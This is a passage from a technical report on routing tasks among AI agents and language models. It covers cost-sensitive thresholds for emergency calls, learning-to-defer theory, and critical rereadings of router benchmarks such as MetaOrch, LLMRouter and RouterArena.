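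| Matching of descriptions | A description of each agent; no results unless developers train the match | Can choose it at once, on the strength of its description | No |
| Running average or bandit | Feedback after each task, usually only for the agents that worked on it | Needs a starting score and trial tasks | Not in the systems above; possible if the feedback measures harm |
| Reinforcement learning | Many complete runs and a way to score the final result | Usually needs more training; practice with changing pools helps | Not in the systems above; possible through the reward |
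| Language model that reads | Descriptions, a small set of recorded cases, or a handbook made from earlier runs | Can use it once somebody adds a description, profile or recorded cases | Not in the systems above; possible through written instructions, without a guarantee that the model follows them |

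## Theory: when choosing among agents helps and what errors cost

A router can improve on a single agent only if different agents are better at different tasks and the router can tell those tasks apart in advance. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) built a formal framework around this idea in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* and tried it in a user study. They call this orchestration, but their system picks one human or AI agent per task and doesn't split tasks into steps.

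### Regions, estimates and constraints

The framework sorts tasks into regions that don't overlap. In a test of general knowledge the regions could be school subjects, and on the emergency line they could be emergencies and form requests. Region $m$ makes up a share $w_m$ of all tasks, and agent $k$ has a chance $p_{km}$ of being correct in it. The agent's overall correctness is then

$$C_k = \sum_m w_m\, p_{km}$$

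Nobody knows these numbers at the start, so the router estimates them from counts as tasks come in. If agent $k$ has been right $n_1$ times and wrong $n_0$ times in region $m$, the estimate is

$$\hat p_{km} = \frac{n_1 + a}{n_1 + n_0 + a + b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are imaginary earlier successes and failures that express the developer's initial belief. With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, an agent starts at 0.80 and moves to 0.83 after one success or 0.67 after one failure. The router estimates the region shares $w_m$ in much the same way. It always takes the agent with the highest estimated value and has no exploration bonus, so if it sees results only from the agents it chooses, an unlucky agent can drop out for good, as with the running averages described earlier.

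Bhatt and colleagues calculate an agent's value by multiplying its correctness in the current region by its overall correctness, as a way of looking ahead to future tasks. This can pass over the best agent for the current task. Suppose emergencies and form requests are equally common. A specialist is right on 90% of emergencies and 30% of forms, and a generalist is right on 80% of both. On an emergency, the specialist scores $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ and the generalist $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The router therefore sends every call to the generalist, and 80% are handled correctly, while choosing by correctness in the current region alone would give 85%. Looking ahead would make sense if picking an agent now committed the router to that agent later, but the router chooses again for each task.

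A yes-or-no mask removes agents that are unavailable or unsuitable. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a rule that only a human may handle high-risk cases. On the emergency line, a mask could bar the records agent from any call that might be an emergency, and no cost saving could override it. But the mask works only if something has already recognized the possible emergency. The regions raise the same difficulty, because the framework assumes that each task arrives with a region label, and a caller who wants a form and has chest pain belongs in both regions.

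### The best single agent as the baseline

To judge whether a pool of agents is worth routing among, Bhatt and colleagues propose a measure they call appropriateness:

$$\mathrm{App} = \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the correctness from always using the best agent for the region, and $C_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is the correctness from picking agents at random. The ratio is 1 when all agents do equally well in each region. The table shows the ratio for two made-up pools of two agents each, with two equally common regions.

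| Pool | Correctness by region | $C_{\max}$ | $C_{\mathrm{rand}}$ | Appropriateness | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 0.9/0.5 and 0.5/0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 0.70 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.9/0.9 and 0.5/0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 0.90 |

With the two specialists, routing raises correctness from 70% to 90%. With the strong and the weak agent, routing does not improve correctness, because sending every task to the strong agent already achieves 90%. Appropriateness is about 1.29 in both cases.

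The same thing happens in simulations by Bhatt and colleagues with four agents and three regions. In their "dominant" pool one agent is best everywhere, and in their "varying" pool each region has a different best agent. Within each region, the two pools have the same four correctness figures, assigned to different agents, so both have an appropriateness of about 2.38. But the best single agent is right 79% of the time in the dominant pool and 33% in the varying one, so a router could more than double correctness in the varying pool but add nothing in the dominant one.

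Bhatt and colleagues present the measure as a way of telling whether agents can be chosen better than at random, and it does that. But an operator who is deciding whether to build a router would otherwise use one good agent for everything, so the comparison has to be with that agent:

$$G = \sum_m w_m \max_k p_{km} \;-\; \max_k \sum_m w_m\, p_{km}$$

This gain is never negative, and it is zero exactly when one agent is best, or tied for best, in every region that occurs. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves more generally that perfect use of whatever information a router has before the agents answer gains at least zero and at most the gap between the best single agent and the oracle.

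A real router uses its information imperfectly and can do worse than the best single agent. Suppose calls are split evenly between emergencies and forms. Agent A is right on 90% of emergencies and 80% of forms, and agent B on 60% and 90%. Using A for everything gives 85% accuracy, and perfect routing gives 90%. If the router misclassifies a share $e$ of each type, it loses 30 percentage points of accuracy on the misrouted emergencies and 10 on the misrouted forms, so its overall accuracy is $0.90 - 0.20e$. If it misclassifies more than a quarter of calls, it is less accurate than using A for everything.

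The oracle's score can overstate the upper limit for routing because it includes lucky successes. If two agents each answer every question correctly half the time, independently and at random, an oracle that looks at the recorded answers scores 75%, but no router can beat 50%. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) makes the same point about routing among language models. In tests of eight fairly small language models, Shihab and colleagues measured gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 points between the best single model and the oracle. The best router that saw only the prompt recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of those gaps.

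Coarse regions can still capture much of the possible gain from routing. In the recorded results examined in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the oracle solved 31 more items than the best single model, and picking one model per task type recovered 19 of those 31. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the same results were used to choose the models and to score the choice.

### What Theorem 3.1 proves

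Bhatt and colleagues also prove a theorem about appropriateness, their Theorem 3.1. They measure the difference between two agents by the largest ratio between their correctness in any region. The theorem states that for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1 there exists a routing problem in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{C_{\max}}{C(\text{randomly picked agent})} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

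The proof constructs such a problem, which for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ has 100 agents and a single region. One agent is always right, and the other 99 are right 90% of the time. A random pick has a 99% chance of being one of the 99, in which case the ratio is $1/0.9$, or about 1.11.

So the theorem proves that suitable problems exist, but it doesn't establish whether a particular pool of agents faces one. The problem in the proof doesn't need a router, because the operator can send everything to the perfect agent. Bhatt and colleagues introduce the result as a lower bound on appropriateness for a given set of agents, based on how much the agents differ, but that bound doesn't hold in general. Suppose two regions are equally common, and one agent has correctness 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second, while the other has 0.5 and 0.8. The agents differ by a factor of 1.8 on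 Bhatt and colleagues' measure, but the pool's appropriateness is only $0.85/0.675$, about 1.26.

The paper's broader claim that routing helps only if agents differ in performance or cost is true, and it doesn't take a theorem to show this, because with identical agents every choice gives the same result. But such differences don't guarantee that routing helps, as the pool with one strong and one weak agent shows.

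### Dividing correctness by cost

When agents have different costs, the framework divides each agent's value by its cost and picks the agent with the highest ratio. An agent's value is its correctness in the region multiplied by its overall correctness. Suppose that in every region, a cheap agent is right 50% of the time and costs 1 unit, while an expensive one is right 90% of the time and costs 4. The scores are $0.5 \times 0.5 / 1 = 0.25$ and $0.9 \times 0.9 / 4 \approx 0.20$, so the framework picks the cheap agent. If value were regional correctness alone, the expensive agent would lose by more, 0.225 to 0.5.

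One of the paper's own simulations contains a starker case, in which the dominant agent has high costs and some weaker agents have very low ones. In the third region, the best agent is right 88% of the time at an average cost of about 110, and another agent is right 30% of the time at a cost of about 1.4. The ratio favors the second agent by a factor of eleven. Bhatt and colleagues do warn that misaligned costs of this kind can eliminate the benefit of orchestration.

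The ratio of accuracy to cost is a reasonable guide when the budget is fixed, the supply of tasks is unlimited, and wrong answers do no harm. With a budget of 400 units, the cheaper agent gets 200 of 400 answers right, while the more expensive one gets 90 of 100 right. But an emergency line has to handle every call once, and each of the cheaper agent's 200 wrong answers would affect a caller.

The ratio also changes with costs that have nothing to do with the choice. If the phone connection adds one unit of cost to every call, whichever agent takes it, the scores become $0.25/2 = 0.125$ and $0.81/5 = 0.162$, and the more expensive agent wins. The rule from the start of this report, expected reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, doesn't have this problem because a cost that all agents share cancels out, but it does require somebody to choose $\lambda$.

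### When a miss does more harm than a false alarm

Correctness counts all errors equally, and on an emergency line they aren't equal. Suppose the router believes that a call has a chance $p$ of being an emergency. If it sends the call to the emergency agent, it risks a false alarm, which costs $C_{\text{false}}$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. If it sends the call elsewhere, it risks a miss, and the expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The emergency agent is the better choice when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, which rearranges to

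$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Elkan (2001) derived this threshold for two-way decisions in general in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and pointed out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/51$, or about 2%. A router that picks the more likely class uses a threshold of 50%. The table counts a false alarm as 1 unit.

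| Chance of an emergency | Cost of sending to the emergency agent | Cost of sending elsewhere | Rule for unequal harms | Likelier class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |
| 20% | 0.80 | 10.00 | Emergency agent | Elsewhere |
| 60% | 0.40 | 30.00 | Emergency agent | Emergency agent |

The two rules give different answers for every call with a 2% to 50% chance of being an emergency. At 20%, picking the likelier class has 12.5 times the expected loss of the other rule. Over a hundred such calls, it would miss about 20 emergencies, while the other rule would send about 80 people to the emergency agent unnecessarily. A test that reports accuracy would rank the rules in the wrong order, because picking the likelier class would be right on about 80 of those calls and the other rule on only about 20.

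This derivation assumes that the emergency agent handles every emergency well and that the other agents handle none. If their chances of handling one are $s_E$ and $s_G$, a wrong assignment adds only the difference to the risk, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}\,(s_E - s_G)}$$

With the earlier values of 0.95 for the emergency agent and 0.60 for the general agent, that comes to $1/18.5$, or 5.4%. The better the general agent is with emergencies, the less often a call needs to go to the emergency agent. The harm of a miss can also vary between calls, for instance with the distance to the nearest hospital, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can then have its own threshold.

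Developers can put the harm weights into the decision or into the training data. To shift a classifier from a 50% threshold to the 2% one, they would keep one in fifty of the non-emergency examples, according to Elkan's formula. But Elkan argues that this rebalancing has little effect on some standard learning methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities. Developers can then also change the weights later without retraining.

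### Learning to defer

Research on learning to defer studies models that can answer a question or pass it to an expert, who may be a person or another system. It grew out of rejection learning, in which a model incurs a fixed penalty each time it declines to answer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argued that the penalty should depend on how well the expert would do on that case. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, the model passes those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For the same reason, escalating a call to a human helps only where the human does better.

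Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all errors count equally, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right on the input as the model's best guess is. For example, a model that is 70% sure should defer to an expert who is right on 80% of such cases. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) show in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* that a system with several experts should defer to the one most likely to be right, unless the model is more likely to be right than that expert.

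*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives each expert a cost, which can be a penalty for being wrong plus a fee for being asked. Bhatt and colleagues divide by the fee instead of adding it. The cost may depend on the right answer, so the threshold for emergencies is a special case. A developer could set the cost of sending a real emergency to the records agent at 1 and the cost of a false alarm at 0.02, which keeps the ratio of 50 and meets the theory's requirement that costs lie between 0 and 1. The best rule is to pick the option with the lowest expected cost. A router among ready-made agents has the same task, except that it can't answer the question itself. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) proves guarantees for this kind of setup, where only the allocation is trained.

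The main guarantee concerns the training loss. A count of wrong choices changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't minimize it directly and needs a smooth substitute. For one expert, Mozannar and Sontag use

$$L = -\log q_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

where $q$ are the model's probabilities for each label and for deferring, $y$ is the right label and $m$ is the expert's answer. The first term rewards probability on the right label, and the second rewards deferring on examples that the expert got right. They prove that this loss is consistent, which means that a system that minimizes its expected value also makes the best possible choice on every input.

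The proof assumes that the system can represent any decision rule and reaches the exact minimum. Learning from data also requires independent examples from the same distribution as future cases, each with the expert's answer recorded. Verma and colleagues extend the guarantee to several experts, which requires training data with every expert's answer to every example.

Mao and colleagues show what happens short of the exact minimum. For a loss of this type with $n$ experts, and a class of models that contains a good enough one, the expected cost exceeds the best achievable by at most

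$$\sqrt{2}\,(n+1)\,\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far the training loss is from its minimum in expectation. With three experts and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is about 0.057. That is nearly three times the 0.02 cost of a false alarm in the example above, so even a very well trained router could be within the bound and still handle false alarms badly. Halving the bound takes a fourfold reduction in $\epsilon$.

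A consistent loss can also train badly. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) analyze several such losses in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. One common loss adds a term for every expert that was right, so an easy case that three experts get right weighs twice as much in training as a hard case that only one gets right. Another avoids this by rewarding only the highest-scoring correct expert, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts. If the general agent starts slightly ahead on calls that it and the emergency agent both handle well, training pushes the emergency agent's score further down on those calls. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's chance of being right separately. In their synthetic tests, this preserved rare specialists that the other losses can suppress.

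Separate estimates also help with calibration. Verma and colleagues show that when all options share one softmax, the estimated chance that expert $j$ is right is $t_j / (1 - \sum_k t_k)$, where $t_j$ is the softmax output for deferring to that expert. Outputs of 0.30 and 0.20 for two experts give estimates of 60% and 40%. If the second output rises to 0.35, its estimate becomes 100%, and the first expert's estimate rises to 86% although its own output hasn't changed. A slightly larger second output would give an estimate above 100%, which is impossible for a probability.

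### Unknown probabilities, changing agents and disputed harms

All these rules use true probabilities, but a router has only estimates. A threshold of 2% leaves little room for error. If the router estimates a 1% chance of an emergency for calls whose true chance is 5%, it sends none of them to the emergency agent, and the average loss per call is 2.5 units instead of 0.95. Only tests can show how well a given system is calibrated at such low probabilities.

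Probabilities that were once right can also go out of date. Elkan gives a correction for the case in which emergencies become more or less common. If their share rises from $b$ to $b'$, the odds of an emergency on each call are multiplied by

$$\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose a router learned from data in which 5% of calls were emergencies, and during a heatwave the share rises to 20%. Correcting for this multiplies the odds by 4.75, so a call that the router puts at 1% has a 4.6% chance of being an emergency, which is above the 2% threshold. The correction works only if emergencies and other calls each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. That may not hold in a heatwave, because heatstroke calls may not look like the emergencies in the training data.

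The available agents can also change over time, and Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* that a fixed pool with recorded predictions from every expert is rare in practice. Their method learns as cases arrive, while experts come and go, and gets feedback only on the option it chose. They prove that its total regret over $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The average regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, though halving the bound on that average takes eight times as many cases. Regret here is the shortfall against the best fixed linear rule, not against the oracle, so a method with low regret can still perform badly if no linear rule does well. The proof also requires that linear rules fit the problem well in a technical sense.

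The method's guarantee requires some random choices. After 1,000 cases it still picks at random among the available options 10% of the time, and after a million, 1% of the time. That is harmless when sorting news articles, one of the tasks Dang, Montreuil and colleagues tested it on, but on an emergency line it carries the risk of exploration described earlier.

The theory does not supply the harm weights, but the threshold depends on them. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9%; at 200 times, it is 0.5%. A call with a 5% chance of being an emergency goes to the emergency agent only under the second weighting. Any threshold an operator sets implies a weighting, even if the operator never discussed harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate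 cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Emergency services have long faced the question of how much over-triage (sending more help than needed) and under-triage (sending less than needed) to accept, and they have not settled it. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, a study of ambulance dispatch, found 78% over-triage and 4.6% under-triage at one center and reported that medical dispatch has no agreed limits for either. It cites an American surgeons' committee on trauma care as recommending 5–10% under-triage and 30–50% over-triage. *Dispatch accuracy of physician-staffed emergency medical services in trauma care* cites the same committee as recommending less than 5% under-triage and 25–35% over-triage.

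The harm from a false alarm also varies. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* reports that 89% of injured patients who didn't need a high-priority response were given one, and warns that this can leave no ambulance for someone who does need it. An unnecessary response on a quiet night uses some fuel and staff time, but if every crew is out, another patient may die. The threshold formula can't account for this difference as long as it treats each call separately.

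## Simulations and benchmarks: how well routers choose

Researchers who test routers determine the right agent for a task in different ways. Some simulate the agents, some record real models' answers to benchmark questions, and others define the right agent by a written rule without running any agents. The meaning of a high score depends on which method they used and which simple routing rule they compared the router with.

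### MetaOrch and its simulated agents

Agrawal and Nargund named their router MetaOrch and tested it on simulated emergency, document and general tasks. They used no real emergency data. Their tasks are random lists of numbers, and an "emergency" is one in which a program has boosted the first two. Each agent has a list of skills $s_i$, a list $e_i$ describing which contexts it knows, and a reliability $r_i$ between 0 and 1. On a task $t$ with context $c$, agent $i$ scores

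$$\mathrm{score}_i = -\lVert s_i - t\rVert + \epsilon_i + \alpha\cos(c, e_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1-r_i)$$

The first term is the distance between the agent's skills and the task's requirements, so a poor match pushes the score far below zero. The last term raises the score when the context is familiar, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise that varies more for less reliable agents.

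A second step turns this score into a quality between 0 and 1, which is a weighted sum of completeness, relevance and confidence. Completeness is $(\mathrm{score}+3)/4$ and relevance is $(\mathrm{score}+2)/3$, both limited to the range 0 to 1. Confidence is the agent's reliability plus a fifth of the noise, also kept within limits. With the paper's example weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, an agent with a score of 0 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a quality of about 0.75, and one with a score of −1 and the same confidence gets 0.51. Completeness and relevance are the same score put on different scales, and there is no actual reply to read and judge.

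The agent with the highest quality on a task becomes the label. MetaOrch, a small neural network, learns to predict that label from the task, the context and the agents' recent results. Even a perfect router would miss some labels, because they depend on noise that isn't in the router's input. The quality formula is the same in all three domains, so it penalizes a mishandled emergency no more than a mishandled document.

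| Way of choosing, over 300 tasks | Selection accuracy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| MetaOrch | 86.3% | 0.731 |
| One fixed agent | 5.7% | 0.751 |
| Each agent in turn | 25.7% | 0.703 |
| Random | 24.3% | 0.697 |

Agrawal and Nargund don't identify the fixed agent, but 5.7% matches GeneralistBot's 17 tasks, which suggests it was that agent. An agent that is rarely the best can still have the highest average if it is a close second on nearly every task. The paper attributes the fixed agent's low accuracy to a lack of contextual awareness, but this doesn't explain why the agent's results were better than the router's.

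### Rereading MetaOrch's confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts how often the router picked each agent when a given agent was best. The paper doesn't label the axes of its matrix, but the text and totals are consistent with rows showing the best agent and columns showing the router's choice.

| Best agent | Tasks | Router chose EmergencyBot | Router chose DocumentBot | Router chose GeneralistBot | Recall |
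|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmergencyBot | 224 | 212 | 12 | 0 | 94.6% |
| DocumentBot | 59 | 13 | 46 | 0 | 78.0% |
| GeneralistBot | 17 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 5.9% |

EmergencyBot was the best choice on 224 of the 300 tasks, so a rule that always picks it would score 74.7% without training. The paper doesn't include that comparison. MetaOrch beats random choice by 62 points but beats this rule by less than 12 points (35 tasks).

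Recall is the share of an agent's tasks that the router sent to it. Averaged over the three agents, MetaOrch's recall is about 59.5%, compared with 33.3% for always picking EmergencyBot. The router learned to recognize document tasks, but it correctly routed only one of the 17 generalist tasks. With so few generalist tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%. The router also sent 12 of the 224 tasks that best suited EmergencyBot to DocumentBot. Those 12 weren't necessarily "emergency" tasks, because the label depends on the agents' scores, not the task's domain.

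Some of the figures don't fit a pool of three agents. Random choice among three should be right about a third of the time, but it was right 24.3% of the time, and taking turns was right 25.7% of the time. Both figures are much closer to the quarter expected with four agents. The training loss also suggests four. A router that gives $n$ agents equal probability has a loss of $\log n$, which is 1.10 for three agents and 1.39 for four, and MetaOrch started at 1.41. The starting loss alone would be weak evidence, because an untrained network never gives exactly equal probabilities. A fourth agent that was never the best and never chosen would explain these figures, but the paper describes only three.

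### Routers that read a real request

MetaOrch's tasks contain no language, so routing them doesn't require working out what somebody wants. The first experiment in *OrchestraBench* tests this skill on the 26 hand-labeled tasks, where a keyword router failed whenever the surface labels were misleading. The four routes are calling a tool, running code, splitting the task up, and answering by reasoning alone. Chen and colleagues also gave the tasks to two routers that read the written description. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, chose correctly on all 26 tasks in each of three passes. The other router compared the words in the description with a fixed sample text for each route, giving rare words more weight. It needed no training and chose correctly on all 10 misleading tasks and 14 of the other 16.

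So the router's input mattered more than its sophistication, at least for descriptions with a clear intent. The sample is small, and a perfect score on 10 tasks is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, while a score of zero is compatible with one as high as 28%. Chen and colleagues also wrote the labels themselves. A caller who asks for a discharge form and mentions chest pain is harder to route, because the description contains two intents.

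That call needs two agents, so a router that must name only one will always leave one out. In *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems*, Bala (2026) therefore had routers choose one to three agents from a catalog of 12, which included agents for database queries, forecasting and plotting. The 3,000 requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Written rules labeled the requests by looking for cues to each capability and for phrases that combine them.

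| Router | F1 | Requests with every required agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder trained on the labels | 89.6 | 74.3% |
| Linear classifier trained on the labels | 71.8 | 66.7% |
| Matching with agent descriptions | 42.6 | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o, given the catalog but no examples | 41.5 | 29.3% |

The F1 score here compares the chosen set of agents with the required one. Despite its F1 of 89.6, the encoder left out at least one required agent on about a quarter of the requests, though it rarely added an unnecessary one.

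The gap between the encoder and GPT-4o is harder to interpret because the encoder trained on 2,400 requests labeled by the same rules that later graded it, while GPT-4o had to infer how those rules divide up a request. Bala notes that GPT-4o often chose a plausible set that didn't match the labels, and doesn't call the labels a universal truth about what users want. The encoder's F1 fell only to 88.0 when Bala kept similar requests out of the test set, so it didn't just memorize near-duplicates. But it may still have learned the labeling rules more than the users' needs. Bala never ran the agents, so there are no results that could settle this.

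Bala also tried subtracting a small penalty for expensive agents before applying the selection threshold. This raised the share of fully covered requests from 74.3% to 92.1% and also raised average cost, both surprising effects for a cost penalty. The likely reason is that the effective threshold was lower. Without the penalty, Bala tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 and chose 0.60. With it, Bala chose a threshold of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.02 per cost level, which is equivalent to thresholds of 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 for the three levels. Bala had not tried these values without the penalty, so a finer search might have produced much of the same gain.

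### Learned routers against one fixed model

When real models answer the questions, a router's results depend on what the models can do as well as on how it chooses. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 16 routers on a shared pool of 18 open models, with tasks covering text, long conversations, images, video and time series. Its headline result is a 14.6% relative improvement over the strongest fixed model. This matches the results on ordinary text tasks, where RouterDC scored 80.56 and always using the largest model scored 70.29. Averaged over all the tasks with objective scores, however, RouterDC scored 36.32, below the smallest model's 37.94. GraphRouter had the best average, 45.46, compared with 38.72 for the largest model.

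The comparison includes only two fixed models, the smallest and the largest, and another of the 18 may well be better than both. EloRouter chooses by each model's overall rating and, as Feng and colleagues describe such routers, ignores the question. It averaged 44.68, less than a point behind GraphRouter. Most of the gain over the largest model may therefore come from choosing a better default model, and little from matching models to questions.

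Their test with real users supports the same conclusion. Fifteen people used the system through Slack and made 234 comparisons between two answers, marking the one they preferred or declaring a tie. Feng and colleagues trained the routers on 32 of the 40 sessions and measured how often the routers' choices agreed with the users' in the other eight. PersonalizedRouter, which takes the user's history into account, agreed 83.1% of the time and EloRouter 82.2%. Most of the reported scores fit 59 test comparisons with half credit for ties. If that is how they were calculated, PersonalizedRouter's lead over EloRouter is half a comparison. Always using the largest model agreed with users only 41.5% of the time. GMTRouter, which ranked first when a language model simulated the users, ranked sixth with real people.

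Feng and colleagues also put routers inside systems of several agents, arranged in five ways, including a chain and a tree. The router received each agent's prompt and picked the language model for that call. They scored the routers on the quality of the final answer.

| Choice of model for each agent | Average score over five arrangements |
|---|---|
| MFRouter | 76.48 |
| SVMRouter | 76.28 |
| EloRouter | 75.32 |
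| Always the largest model | 71.48 |
| GraphRouter | 69.24 |

Six of the seven learned routers beat the largest model. But EloRouter again came close to the top, and GraphRouter fell from first place in the earlier comparison to last. MFRouter, which had scored below the largest model on ordinary text questions, rose. A router's rank on single questions is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will perform inside a larger system.

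*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests a router that chooses among nine ways of organizing an agent, such as debate between several copies or a memory of past cases. The router follows rules derived from earlier runs and scored 0.729 on business questions, against 0.725 for the best single method. The rules could use each question's category and difficulty, which the benchmark supplies. A router in real use would have to estimate both, and its mistakes could easily erase the 0.004 gain.

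The methods differ more on the benchmark's interactive tasks, so routing has more room to help there, but Yang and colleagues tested the router only on the questions. In a supply-chain game, cooperative discussion between agents had the lowest cost of the nine methods, about 19,400, when the underlying model was DeepSeek-V3, but the highest, 54,700, when it was GPT-4.1. A router that had learned from the DeepSeek-V3 results would have picked the worst method for GPT-4.1.

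### Larger comparisons and commercial routers

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers on 21 datasets, using recorded answers from the models. When choosing among 20 small models, the leading routers did about equally well, including one that only groups similar questions and uses the model that did best on each group. Replacing the text encoder with a much weaker one made no significant difference. The leading routers also came close to the performance of a rule that uses one model per dataset, so they seem to have learned mainly to identify a question's subject.

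In a second test with 13 large models, GPT-5 was the best single model. The best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. Several other routers failed to beat GPT-5, and OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate in relative terms. OpenRouter chose from its own pool of models, so that figure reflects both which models were available and how well it chose among them.

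*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 12 routers on 8,400 questions in 44 categories. All of them fell short of the oracle, mostly because they chose expensive models when a cheaper one would do. One router, NIRT-BERT, cost 378% as much as using its best model alone and was no more accurate. Two others, vLLM-SR and CARROT, cut costs by about 35% while losing less than 2% of accuracy. When Lu and colleagues reworded the questions and added typos, many routers often chose a different model. This is harmless if both models would answer well, but not if a typo sends a caller with chest pain to the records agent instead of the emergency agent.

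The most recent of these comparisons, *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), is also the least favorable to routers. Wang, White and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. They compared each router with a baseline that picks at random between two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in whatever proportion matches the router's cost. Suppose a cheap model is right 60% of the time at a cost of 1 unit per question, and a strong one is right 80% of the time at 11 units. Sending a random half of the questions to each gives 70% accuracy at an average cost of 6 units, so a router with that cost has to exceed 70% to beat the baseline.

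None of the 14 settings beat this kind of baseline. The closest, a version of vLLM's router fitted to the researchers' own training data, was 1.0 point behind, within the margin of error. The worst was 10.5 points behind. Some routers had no access to Gemini 3.7 Flash, but they still didn't beat the random baseline when Wang and colleagues restricted it to the models each router could use.

The routers' choices had little to do with how hard a question was, and Wang and colleagues trace this to the usual goal of maximizing accuracy for a given cost. In a standard model from exam statistics, a language model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta-d)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Replacing a weak model with a strong one then gains

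$$\sigma(\theta_{\text{strong}}-d)-\sigma(\theta_{\text{weak}}-d)$$

If the strong model has an ability of 2 and the weak model 0, using the strong model raises the chance of a correct answer by 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1, but by only 4 points at a difficulty of 5, where both models usually fail. A router that maximizes average accuracy therefore gains little by sending the hardest questions to the strong model. In the benchmark data, sending the second-hardest fifth of questions to the strong model raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than sending the hardest fifth.

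Short answers distort the choice in a similar way, because a router can score well by using the strong model where it is cheapest. Upgrading the fifth of questions with the shortest answers cost 1.5% as much as upgrading the hardest fifth, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower. Wang and colleagues built a router that does respond to difficulty, but it also did no better than random choice. They conclude that a router can add little once somebody has picked two good models.

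That conclusion applies to general-purpose models answering test questions, not to agents with different permissions. Choosing at random between an agent that can send an ambulance and one that can't would be a poor rule, however little it cost.

### Routers that collapse onto one choice

A router can also default to one model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), one small model was labeled the right choice for 79.3% of 3,000 test questions. Three versions of a trained router matched that figure by picking the small model nearly every time. Removing their input features changed nothing, so the routers weren't using the questions.

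A router with 79.3% accuracy can do much worse when the questions change. On general instructions like those in the test set, the collapsed router's answers were right 78.7% of the time, while perfect routing would have reached 86.6%. On medical exam questions, they were right 39.2% of the time, while perfect routing would have reached about 83.3%. MetaOrch has a milder version of this problem. It chose its rarest label once in 300 tasks, which barely lowered its overall accuracy.

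Other routers collapse toward expensive models. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested routers that stay within a cost limit per question. As the limit rose, several sent almost every question to GPT-4, the strongest of 11 models. The oracle, which picks the cheaper model when two are equally good, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions. On 94.7% of the questions, at least two equally good options had different prices, so the routers had many chances to overpay.

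Moslem and Kelleher describe an explanation in which small prediction errors decide between nearly tied models. Lai and colleagues tested whether errors are enough by adding random noise to the models' scores. The expensive model came out ahead in about half of the close cases, as expected by chance. When they also gave generally stronger models a small constant bonus, it came out ahead in 79.3% of them. They then split the scores of trained routers into each model's average and the part that varies with the question. For a router that predicts scores by regression, the averages alone favored the expensive model 98.6% of the time, while the question-specific parts showed no such preference.

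These routers have learned which model is best overall and apply that knowledge even where it makes no difference. Lai and colleagues propose a router that ranks models by quality and chooses the cheaper one only when two are about equally good. Removing the averages would have been worse, because they also help identify the better models.

### The gap to the oracle choice

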